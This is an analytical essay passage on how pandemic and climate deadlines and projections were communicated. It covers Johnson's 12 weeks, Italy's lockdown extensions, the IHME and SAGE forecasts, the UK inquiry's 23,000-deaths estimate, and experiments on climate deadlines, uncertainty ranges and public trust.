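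### Twelve weeks in Britain and three dates in Italy

On 19 March 2020 Johnson said that Britain could "turn the tide within the next 12 weeks". In the *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), he was "absolutely confident" that the country could beat the virus, but only if everybody took the steps he had outlined. BBC News' *PM* reported that when reporters pressed him on the 12 weeks, he said he did not know how long it would go on. The next day he called the 12 weeks an "ambition".

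It is hard to say whether Boris Johnson was right that Britain could "turn the tide" within 12 weeks, because he never defined the phrase. When the 12 weeks ended on 11 June 2020, the first wave had receded and England was about to reopen its shops. The virus remained, though, and Johnson ordered further national lockdowns in November and January. His vague wording was harder to prove wrong than a fixed end date would have been, but anyone who took the 12 weeks as the length of the crisis had reason to feel misled.

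On 9 March, Italy's government announced a national lockdown until 3 April. On 1 April it extended this to 13 April, and on 10 April to 3 May, so the lockdown lasted eight weeks instead of the planned less than four. During that time, Birx showed Americans a graph of Italy's falling case numbers as a source of "a lot of hope", according to Michigan Public (2020).

### Whether extensions reduced compliance

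Italy's changing lockdown dates let researchers study how people react to extensions. *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures* (Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues, 2023) reports three surveys, each of about 900 Italians, from March and April 2020. The researchers reminded respondents of the official end date and asked when they thought the lockdown would actually end. They then described three possible extensions, lasting a few weeks, a few months or indefinitely, and asked how each would affect respondents' willingness to self-isolate.

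In each case, between 63 and 70 percent of people said they would carry on as before. The share who would isolate less rose from 12.4 percent for an extension of a few weeks to 19.5 percent for an indefinite one. The ratio of people who would isolate less to people who would change nothing also depended on their expectations. It was about 1.5 times as high when the extension was longer than expected as when it matched expectations, and twice as high when it was much longer. Among people who had believed the official date, it was 2.7 times as high. An extension shorter than expected made no clear difference.

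Only 2.8 percent of Italians surveyed in March believed the restrictions would end on the official date, but nearly 40 percent did by late April. This could explain why, according to location data from about 170,000 phones, Italians kept their distance after the first extension, which most had expected, but began to mix more after the second.

The evidence is limited because people reported what they intended to do, and the researchers could not assign expectations at random. Those who expected an early end may have been less worried about the virus, although the results held when the researchers allowed for fear of infection in the first survey. The effect shrank but did not disappear in an analysis that accounted more fully for both expectations and the length of the extension. By the second extension, the weather was better and cases were falling, which would have drawn people out anyway.

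Other surveys show that people grew tired of restrictions but don't isolate the effect of a missed date. In Gallup polls cited in The Fiscal Times' *Birx Contradicts Trump, Warns Pandemic Entering 'Most Deadly Phase'*, the share of Americans who always or often practised social distancing fell from 92 percent in April 2020 to 72 percent in September, after the federal guidelines had expired. In the Swiss panel study *Fatigue during the COVID-19 pandemic*, young adults' compliance and their support for the measures fell considerably between the first lockdown and the second. Those who trusted politicians more were more likely to accept the measures, and so to follow them. A broken promise could therefore reduce compliance by reducing trust, but the study did not test that.

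### The case for a short first period

Defenders of the 15 days can argue that nobody would have accepted a longer period at the start. That argument is most convincing for Trump himself, because Birx had to persuade his administration to accept even two weeks, and a week later he was talking about reopening by Easter. Some people also find a hard measure easier to bear if they know when it will end. In August 2020 Birx described a nursing-home resident who had told her, "We can't keep this up", and asked for a timeline, according to The Independent's *White House coronavirus adviser Deborah Birx says she wishes US had locked down like Italy*.

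The argument is weaker for the public. In the first Italian survey, 54.5 percent of people expected the lockdown to last months longer or indefinitely, yet Italians stayed at home. Californians received an open-ended order three days after the White House announced its 15 days. At the time, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan told The New York Times that 30 days made more sense than 15. Judging by the Italian answers, an indefinite lockdown would have reduced compliance somewhat, but most people said they would tolerate it.

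Governments also had a third option besides a short promise and an indefinite order. The Harvard ethics paper held that distancing orders should come with a clear timetable for either ending them or reviewing them and, if justified, extending them. Briscese and colleagues similarly advise governments to warn people that an extension may be necessary and, ideally, to say which indicators will decide it. Fauci came close to this when he called the 15 days a trial, but he didn't say what numbers would end it.

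## Later COVID-19 projections and the inquiries, 2020 to 2025

Projections of COVID-19 deaths continued to mislead people after March 2020. An American forecast in April 2020 was far too low, and British scenarios in October 2020 and December 2021 were far too high. American modellers then began to state their assumptions more carefully. In 2025 Britain's public inquiry criticised ministers for mistaking scenarios for forecasts, but in its own summary it presented a modelling estimate as fact.

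### IHME's 60,000 American deaths

In the spring of 2020 the White House relied heavily on a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. Owen Dyer reported in the BMJ that IHME first forecast 90,000 American deaths by 4 August, then cut the forecast to 60,000 in April. A week later it raised the figure to 68,000, with a range of 30,188 to 175,965, according to KQED, a California broadcaster. In May it nearly doubled the forecast to 134,475. About 155,000 Americans had died by 4 August.

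Imperial's program simulated how people infect one another. IHME's early model instead fitted a curve to the number of deaths, as the statistics blog post *Hey, let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* (2020) pointed out. The researchers based the curve on places where deaths had already peaked, beginning with Wuhan, and assumed that daily deaths would fall as fast as they had risen. On such a curve, half of all deaths come after the peak. About 30,000 Americans had died by mid-April, when daily deaths were near their peak, which gives

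2 × 30,000 = 60,000.

But the Chinese authorities had sealed off Wuhan and confined people to their homes. In the United States, restrictions were looser and differed between states, and daily deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen. Britta Jewell and colleagues, quoted by KQED, objected to the "likely incorrect assumption" that distancing has the same effect everywhere.

The forecasts were also unstable, because a few days of new data could shift the projected peak and all the later figures. IHME's forecast for New York rose from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days. Its British forecast fell from 66,000 deaths to about 37,500 within days, with none projected after 31 May, according to SouthGATV's *An influential model projects coronavirus deaths will stop this summer*. By early July, British death certificates had recorded about 55,000 COVID-19 deaths.

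The philosopher Andrew Schroeder (2021) defends IHME's model as a conditional projection, although IHME's staff described it as a forecast. The model projected 60,000 American deaths if strict distancing continued, and many Americans were about to stop distancing. That explains part of the later gap, but it can't explain why the toll passed 60,000 as early as 29 April, when few states had begun to reopen and most of the people dying had caught the virus weeks earlier. The range published with the 68,000 figure was much more useful, since it included the eventual toll.

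IHME soon replaced the curve with a model of how the virus spreads and began to publish scenarios. In *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020) projected about 511,000 deaths by the end of February 2021 if states reimposed distancing orders whenever daily deaths passed eight per million people. They calculated that near-universal mask-wearing could prevent about 130,000 of those deaths. The actual toll was about 513,000, but the match was partly luck, because many states passed the threshold that winter without reimposing the orders.

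### The chart of 4,000 deaths a day

Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England at a press conference on 31 October 2020. His chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, showed a chart there of projections from four modelling groups. The highest line, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December. Goodenough noted in *Vallance and Whitty hit back over 'scary' lockdown graph criticism* that this was a reasonable worst case. According to the news site Reaction, the modellers had drawn it up on 9 October, and Cambridge had updated its model twice since then.

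Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, compared the four lines with the number of people actually dying. They estimated the values from the image of the chart, so the figures are approximate:

| Modelling group | Projected deaths on 1 November |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
| Imperial College | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 |
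| Warwick | 234 |
| Actual daily average | Just over 200 |

New restrictions can hardly explain the error in the highest line. England introduced tiered local restrictions on 14 October, only 18 days before 1 November, and a typical death came about 23 days after infection.

The advisers had better evidence for acting, which did not depend on the 4,000 figure. They told MPs on the Science and Technology Committee that the modellers' six-week projections had been "pretty good". These suggested that, if nothing changed, hospital admissions would pass the level of the first wave towards the end of November and deaths could match it in mid-December. But the shorter-term slides also contained errors. The Jersey Evening Post reported that officials later lowered the top projections of nearly 9,000 hospital admissions and 1,400 deaths a day.

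Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, wanted more openness about the data and how officials had made the predictions, according to the BBC's *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown*. The regulator noted in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* that the government had published the sources for the slides three days after showing them. A health minister, Lord Bethell, told the House of Lords that the regulator's concern was unpublished material, "not the statistics", and blamed how quickly officials had prepared the press conference. That was a fair account of the regulator's main complaint, but the delay also hid a problem with the statistics. If the sources had appeared with the chart, anyone could have seen at once that its highest line was three weeks old and already wrong.

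Deaths peaked at about 1,300 a day in January 2021, after the lockdown had ended and a more contagious variant had spread. This doesn't test the December projection, because that projection assumed no lockdown.

Heather Hallett, chair of the Covid inquiry, concluded in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) that ministers "failed to grasp" the difference between forecasts and scenarios. The government had publicly justified the lockdown with draft worst-case scenarios, and critics attacked the modellers when the deaths did not occur. Whitty told her that scenarios "were not presented as predictions". But he and Vallance had shown one on television as the prime minister was announcing a lockdown, and many viewers would naturally have taken it for a prediction.

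### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread rapidly in Britain, modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine projected about 25,000 to 75,000 deaths in England by the end of April 2022 if the government added nothing to its existing rules on masks, home working and Covid passes. A week later SPI-M-O, the committee that coordinated modelling for the government, summarised scenarios in which deaths peaked at 600 to 6,000 a day.

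England's government added no major restrictions, so the policy condition held and the outcome tests the projections better than usual. Deaths peaked at under 300 a day. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the whole United Kingdom had just over 30,000 Covid-19 deaths between November 2021 and June 2022. England has about 84 percent of the population, which suggests roughly 25,000 deaths there in those eight months. England's toll for the five months that the London modellers covered was therefore probably close to or below their lowest projection.

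The main reason was that most of the scenarios assumed Omicron was as severe as Delta, the variant it replaced, when it proved considerably milder. On 18 December Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, asked SPI-M-O's chairman, Graham Medley, on Twitter why the modellers had not included a milder Omicron. Medley replied that such a scenario would not help ministers, who would have nothing to decide if it came true. He added, "We generally model what we are asked to model." Nelson took this to mean that officials had asked only for bad outcomes, with no indication of how likely they were.

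The exchange doesn't show that officials ordered modellers to leave out good news. Medley later complained to the inquiry that in 2020 the government had told modellers too little about its plans and what it would count as success, according to openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*. But his reason for omitting a mild scenario was weak. Ministers had to decide on restrictions before anyone knew how severe Omicron was, and a lockdown that made sense against a severe variant might not be justified if a mild one was likely. Without a mild scenario, "600 to 6,000 deaths a day" also looked like the full range of possible outcomes, although it covered only the assumptions the modellers had chosen to test.

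### The American scenario hub

American modellers had already begun to choose their scenarios more systematically. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, launched in December 2020, gave several teams the same scenarios and combined their results. A round normally had four scenarios, which combined different assumptions about two uncertain factors. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the organisers chose these factors from vaccination, restrictions, new variants and fading immunity, and vaccination featured in 11 of the first 16 rounds.

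In September 2021, for example, the teams projected the coming winter with and without vaccination of children aged 5 to 11, and with and without a more contagious variant. An official could see how many lives vaccination was projected to save with or without the variant, and how much the variant changed the outcome. Since every team used the same assumptions, differences between their results came from the models. The British chart of 31 October 2020 had shown four lines without making clear why they differed.

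The organisers pooled the teams' probabilities, which kept disagreements between teams visible. If one team expects 100 to 200 deaths and another expects 500 to 600, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 300 to 400, which neither team expects. Pooling their probabilities gives a range from 100 to 600 with a gap between 200 and 500.

Howerton and colleagues found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks, until an unexpected variant made their assumptions invalid. In the 31 percent of scenario-weeks when the assumptions were close enough to reality for a fair test of the models, the combined projections were consistently more reliable than any single team's, and their ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should. Anyone who treated one of the four scenarios as a forecast would often have been misled by its assumptions, however good the models were.

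Health departments want this kind of work. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes software that lets new groups of teams start faster. It cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modelling would help them in the next emergency. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a guide for those departments, begins by distinguishing forecasts from scenarios.

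### The inquiry's 23,000 deaths

The most widely quoted number from Hallett's report, published on 20 November 2025, was a retrospective estimate. The executive summary stated that "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

The estimate came from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Most of them worked at Imperial College, and Neil Ferguson was among them. They built a model that divided people by age and included hospitals and care homes, then fitted it to each of England's seven health regions using records of deaths, hospital patients, virus tests and antibodies. The model let the rate of transmission change around the dates of major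 policies. To estimate the effect of an earlier lockdown, the researchers moved the changes of March 2020 forward by a week and ran the epidemic again. Deaths up to 1 July fell from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600:

48,600 − 25,600 = 23,000.

The second figure had a range of 15,900 to 38,400, so the number of deaths avoided could have been between about 10,000 and 33,000. Delaying the lockdown by a week would have raised deaths to 132,800. A week mattered so much because infections were multiplying rapidly. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a different model and found that there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if both voluntary and compulsory measures had begun a week earlier.

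These calculations assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when fewer had died and the danger was less visible. Knock and colleagues also warned that, unless the government brought forward its autumn measures too, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave because fewer people would have been immune. Some of the 23,000 people might therefore have died later in 2020.

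The wording became more certain as the figure was repeated. Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths, and so did the main body of the inquiry's report. In her spoken statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%". The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) was more cautious, with "may have saved" in its headline. The headline of *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025), from the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, expressed no doubt, though the story mentioned modelling. BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths", but it specified that the figure covered only the first wave and noted that the inquiry had not claimed the pandemic's overall toll would have been lower.

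In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the inquiry. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, he objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the result. His more basic objection was that the executive summary attributed all of the 23,000 to the lockdown. Ferguson had confirmed that the modellers moved both the lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the figure was their combined effect.

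Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was "too definitive" and promised stronger checks on future summaries. He argued that the point about voluntary measures did not change the inquiry's position, because the published study had not made it clear and Hallett had relied on all the evidence. This is a reasonable defence of her broader conclusion that acting earlier would have saved many lives, but it does not support the claim that a legal order alone would have saved 23,000. The distinction between voluntary and compulsory measures matters to Hallett's own account, because she thought that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

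Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, whom Johnston quoted, went further and accused the inquiry of treating a "what if" as history, the mistake it had criticised ministers for. They were right about the executive summary but wrong to say the modelling had not appeared in a scientific journal, because *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021. UnHerd (2025) called the estimate "simply not credible", citing a review of many studies which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average. But that review compared lockdowns with milder policies, while Knock and colleagues estimated the effect of starting all the measures a week sooner. The 3 percent figure is a stronger objection to the executive summary, which attributed the whole reduction to the legal order.

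## Whether deadlines and alarming numbers mobilise people or cost trust

Campaigners who used the "twelve years" slogan hoped that a deadline would spur people to act. Some critics expected it to make people despair, and Asayama and colleagues feared that people would stop believing climate scientists once the date passed. Experiments give the campaigners modest support and have found little sign of despair. They provide much less evidence about long-term trust, because most end minutes after participants read a message.

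### An experiment with the twelve-year deadline

Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested the slogan in a 2021 study in *Environmental Communication*. According to UCF, where Kohl teaches, they randomly divided more than 1,000 members of an online survey panel into three groups. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action on climate change. Another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it. The control group read nothing.

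Compared with the control group, people who read the deadline article considered climate change more severe and were keener for the government to prioritise it. They also felt more able to do something about it, both individually and together. Kohl found no sign of despair, which would have made them feel less able to act.

The article refuting the deadline also made readers feel more able to act. Kohl suggests this was because it told them that action makes a difference at any time. However, only the deadline article raised support for political action above the control group's level.

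This doesn't show that the deadline article worked better than the refutation. Two articles can have nearly the same effect even if only one differs from the control group by a statistically significant amount. UCF reports only the comparisons with the control group, without effect sizes. Since that group read nothing, some of the effect may have come from reading anything about climate change. An editor has to choose between the two articles, so the difference between them matters more, and the more accurate one also left readers feeling capable.

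### Time left instead of a date

In 2018, "in twelve years" and "by 2030" meant the same thing, but people may react to them differently. In *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, Tetik and Faro (2025) found that 93 percent of the online climate articles they analysed used dates. They then ran experiments to test whether giving the number of years left made a threat feel closer.

In one study, some participants read that the Amazon rainforest would become a savannah by 2064 if deforestation continued at its current rate. Others read that this would happen in 41 years. On a scale from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long), people who saw the date rated the time remaining at 2.46 on average, and people who saw the number of years rated it at 2.17. The second wording conveyed more urgency even though both versions stated the condition about deforestation.

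Giving a deadline as a number of years rather than a date seems to make it feel sooner only when the outcome is unpleasant. In an experiment with 800 people, "within 40 years" felt sooner than "by 2063" when Andean bears faced extinction, but the wording made no clear difference when the bears were expected to be thriving. Earlier research on money found that a payment people look forward to feels further away when they are told how long they must wait rather than the date.

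Tetik and Faro also tested the wording on a real news app. They sent 23,035 users a notification that drought would displace 700 million people either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". About 1.9 percent of users clicked on the "by 2030" version and 2.5 percent on the "in 7 years" version, a difference of about six people in every thousand. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* describes the same result as 25 percent greater engagement. The increase calculated from the rounded click rates is about 32 percent, but rounding could explain most of the gap between the two figures.

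A click shows interest in a story but may not lead to action. In another experiment, which came closer to measuring action, Tetik and Faro asked 295 people to choose between a charity for Andean bears and one for sea turtles, and promised to give $100 to the choice of one randomly selected participant. The bears' charity got 41 percent of the choices when its page gave a date for the bears' extinction and 54 percent when it gave the number of years left. But participants were choosing where the researchers' money went, so the result doesn't show that a countdown would make anyone give more of their own.

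The notification was also an example of a figure quoted without its conditions. A widely quoted United Nations estimate was that water scarcity would displace between 24 million and 700 million people by 2030. Users in both groups saw only the top of that range, worded as something that "will" happen.

King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports that the research has appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, and suggests that organisations could engage the public more by moving away from dates. One drawback of using a countdown instead is that it soon goes out of date. Anyone who repeated "twelve years" in 2020 was implying a deadline of 2032, whereas "by 2030" would still have been correct. The experiments concerned the time until a harm occurs, but "twelve years to act" gives the time until action is supposedly useless, and people may respond to that differently.

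### Frightening messages in larger comparisons

Separate experiments are hard to compare because researchers use different audiences and measure different outcomes. In a megastudy, many teams test their messages at the same time on the same outcomes. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes one in which nearly 250 researchers tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,000 people in 63 countries.

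Messages about the dire effects of climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 percent, more than any other approach tested. But they reduced support for climate policy among sceptics, and they reduced the effort that participants as a whole put into a dull proofreading task that earned donations for planting trees. A campaigner who looked only at sharing would have judged the messages a success.

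The other effects were small. Stressing that climate change affects people here and now strengthened belief in it the most, by 2.3 percent. Belief had limited room to rise, since 86 percent of participants already recognised the threat. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 percent. None of the 11 approaches increased the tree-planting effort.

Some results for single countries look more dramatic. Stressing the scientific consensus raised support for climate policy by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. But if the researchers had divided the participants equally between the countries, the 11 approaches and a control group, each group would have had only

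59,000 / (63 × 12) ≈ 78 people.

With almost 700 comparisons between groups of this size, chance alone would produce some large differences.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 approaches in 7,624 American adults. People's intentions to act increased most when they imagined themselves in a bad future that could result from failing to address climate change. This exercise made them more afraid and angrier. Writing a letter for a child they knew to read as an adult came a close second, and made people both angrier and more hopeful. Frightening people can therefore motivate them, at least when they imagine the bad future themselves.

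Several of the exercises about the future made people more willing to act, although none made climate change feel closer. This suggests that a threat doesn't have to feel near to motivate people, which slightly weakens the case for countdowns. The researchers measured only intentions. Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025) also points out that all the participants already accepted that humans are changing the climate, so the results may not apply to the sceptics whom dire messages put off in the larger study.

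Another American megastudy, Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions to Catalyze Public, Political, and Financial Climate Advocacy*, tested 17 ways of increasing support for climate advocacy on about 31,000 participants. The most consistently effective was an exercise in which people learned how campaigns had succeeded and how taking part could make them happier and bring them friends. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

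Reading a letter seems to affect people less than writing one. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from an unnamed person in the future, or one written as if by their own child in the future. Both letters made parents more concerned for future generations than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity. This was a harder test than Sinclair and colleagues set, because it compared the letters with a factual report, whereas they compared their exercises with no intervention.

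The evidence for hopeful messages, which critics of alarming ones often recommend, is no stronger. *Hopium or empowering hope?* pooled earlier experiments and found that attempts to raise hope increased engagement with climate change by 0.08 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had seen a hopeful message would be more engaged than one who hadn't about 52 percent of the time. Longer, more involved exercises had an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, but only two experiments had tried them.

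Neither the 63-country study nor Sinclair and colleagues' included a deadline, so Kohl and Stenhouse's experiment remains the most direct test of the slogan.

### "Emergency" and "crisis"

Some newspapers began to write "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" instead of "climate change" at about the time the slogan was spreading. Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart tested the three terms in 2021, using news stories presented as Twitter posts. The choice of term had no effect on people's engagement with climate change, but "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and newsworthy than "climate change" did. The subject of the story mattered more. Stories about the effects of climate change made people more afraid, less hopeful and less trusting of the news than stories about efforts to limit it.

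Hoffman (2021) wrote in *New Report Reveals Media's Climate Alarmism Irks Readers* that a study had found alarmist phrases made people less engaged in environmental advocacy, but the abstract she quoted reports no such effect. Her headline was closer to the study's finding on credibility.

In 2024 Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reported a similar comparison among more than 5,000 Americans. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" did not cause more concern than the familiar terms "climate change" and "global warming". A stronger word alone therefore seems to do little to mobilise people, and it may reduce their trust in an article that uses it.

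### Surveys of despair among young people

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Britain, the United States, India and Nigeria. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56 percent agreed that "humanity is doomed". More than 45 percent said their feelings about the climate interfered with their daily lives. In 2024 Eric Lewandowski and colleagues published a survey of almost 16,000 Americans in the same age group, and 58 percent were very or extremely worried.

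Neither survey can show that deadlines caused these answers, though doomsday messages are sometimes blamed for them. The researchers did not randomly choose who saw the slogan. They also had no answers from the same people before October 2018, so nobody can tell how many were already in despair when the headlines appeared.

Young people's distress about climate change has other plausible causes besides alarming headlines. In the ten-country survey, those who thought their government was failing on climate change tended to be more distressed. In the American survey, those who said their area had suffered more kinds of severe weather were more distressed and also more eager for action. Young people who already despair may also pay more attention to headlines about doom.

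The differences between countries also don't fit well with the idea that the slogan made young people feel doomed. The best-known campaigns using the twelve-year deadline took place in Britain and the United States, where 51 and 46 percent of young people agreed that humanity was doomed, compared with about 74 percent in India. This is weak evidence that the slogan wasn't to blame, since the countries also differ in wealth, weather and exposure to news.

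*Framing the climate crisis* used software to analyse how journalists and interest groups responded to IPCC reports from 2013 to 2022, and found only limited changes in the tone and content of news stories and environmental groups' statements. If the media were making people fatalistic, their coverage might have become more fatalistic over that period. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a study in which American public discussion placed the transformation of the planet at around 2060, even as talk of urgency increased. Plans and targets stayed about 16 years away, which means their dates moved a year later every year, so most of this discussion involved no approaching deadline.

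### Stating a range

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, to test the common fear that admitting uncertainty reduces trust (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*). In the first, participants read about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told in words that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

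Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, extended the test to projections. In May 2020 they gave 2,309 people in Britain an estimate of daily COVID-19 deaths, either for the past week or for the coming one. The projection was 591 deaths a day, and some participants also saw its range, from 371 to 1,081. Participants in both studies rated how far they trusted the number on a scale from 1 to 7:

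| Experiment | Figure alone | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues: unemployment, tigers, temperature | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Kerr and colleagues: COVID-19 deaths, past and coming week | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

The difference between the figure alone and the figure with a range was not statistically significant in either experiment. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal caveat. The caveat also lowered trust in the people who produced the number by 0.21, while a range had almost no effect on it.

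In an experiment on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a story on unemployment. Readers who saw that the rate was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect, probably because few people read it as a warning that the number might be wrong.

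People who learn that a figure could be much higher or lower should trust it a little less.

These experiments used ordinary statistics and a projection for the next week. Long-range climate predictions are much more uncertain. In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a representative sample of about 1,200 Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Some saw only the most likely figure, some also saw the worst case, and others saw the best and worst cases as well. Giving both ends of the range increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The increase disappeared when the scientists also said that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

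Howe and colleagues' result suggests that officials who publish only a worst case, as British advisers did during the pandemic, may give up the trust that a full range would earn them. But complete candour can undo that gain, as the true statement about storm surges did in their study. Kerr and colleagues describe the wider research on climate projections as mixed, with some experiments finding that stating uncertainty increases trust and others finding no effect.

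### Alarming projections and later revisions

Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner studied how Americans reacted to COVID-19 models in May and June 2020, as the projections were changing. Their five experiments included more than 6,000 adults, according to Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). One experiment used a text that emphasised the catastrophe of ignoring the models, based on an article in *The Atlantic* that had called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". The text increased support for using models to guide policy by 21 percent, mostly among people who knew less about science.

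The title of Cornell's press release therefore describes the opposite of what the researchers measured. Kriner told Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, that sensational messages could win support in the short term but do harm later, when new data contradicted them. Kreps and Kriner found that people trusted science less after reading about reversals in the predictions. But they did not alarm people with a projection, wait for it to fail and then measure their trust again, so the long-term harm is an inference from separate results.

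The effect of criticism also depended on who made it. A quotation in which New York's Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, disparaged the models reduced support for using them by 13 percent, while criticism from Republicans had little effect. The researchers suggest that people expected Republicans to attack the models and were surprised to hear a Democrat do so. If they are right, a climate scientist who publicly disowns an alarming figure may reduce trust in it more than sceptics who mock it. Myles Allen took that risk when he objected to the twelve-year slogan, though he presumably thought leaving it uncorrected was riskier.

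Kreps and Kriner disagree with the British researchers about whether giving a range reduces trust. Kerr and colleagues report that Americans in Kreps and Kriner's study trusted scientists less when a projection of COVID-19 deaths was given as a range instead of a single number. Kreps and Kriner concluded that stating a range was more honest but came "at a cost of eroding public confidence". Yet in Cornell's press release, Kreps said leaders could acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science. The disagreement may arise partly because Kreps and Kriner measured trust in scientists in general, while Kerr and colleagues asked about the people who had produced the number. The death projections had also become a partisan issue in the United States.

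An earlier American experiment tested how people respond when a government changes its message. In early April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 people the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths, after reminding some of them that President Trump had previously played down the threat. Those who got the reminder adjusted their own estimates less in response to the projection and reported lower trust in the government.

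The experiment shows that reminding people of an official's past statements can weaken the effect of a new warning. It doesn't show how people react after a false alarm, because Trump's error had been to reassure them. His critics may also have objected more to the original reassurance than to his change of message.

### False alarms in weather warnings

Weather forecasters have more experience with warnings that don't come true. In the United States, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different records of false alarms. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 percent more people. This suggests people who had heard many false alarms were slower to take shelter, though the researchers inferred that from casualties and didn't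 observe what people did.

Surveys don't consistently support this explanation. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues questioned 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for a study published in 2019. Most respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the real rate in their counties. The real rate also did not predict whether they said they would take shelter.

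In a controlled experiment in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Participants received computer-generated advice on when to expect ice. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice made people more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

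This is good evidence for stating probabilities, but it comes from warnings about tornadoes and icy roads. People hear many weather warnings and soon find out whether each was right, so they can learn roughly how far to trust them. A person may hear only a few climate deadlines in a lifetime, each more than a decade away, and people may disagree about whether the predicted disaster happened.

### What happens when a deadline expires

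Across the experiments, alarming messages can briefly raise concern or attention, but they increase action that takes money or effort less or not at all. The experiments also mostly show that people tolerate numerical ranges better than vague caveats. Dropping a range therefore does little to protect trust, though presenting only the worst case or a countdown may gain some attention.

None of these studies tested whether drawing attention with a deadline reduces trust after the deadline passes. Kohl and Stenhouse measured reactions to the twelve-year deadline when it was still years away. Kreps and Kriner studied projections that were revised with new data, which is different from a deadline passing. The weather studies examined real false alarms, but those warnings covered only hours or minutes.

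Enough predictions have now expired to test the question; Rode and Fischbeck alone found 48. Researchers could show some people the 2017 warning that the world had three years to safeguard the climate, show others the same warning with its conditions, and then measure how both groups respond to a new deadline. The experiment would also test whether keeping the conditions protects scientists' reputations, as many scientists assume.

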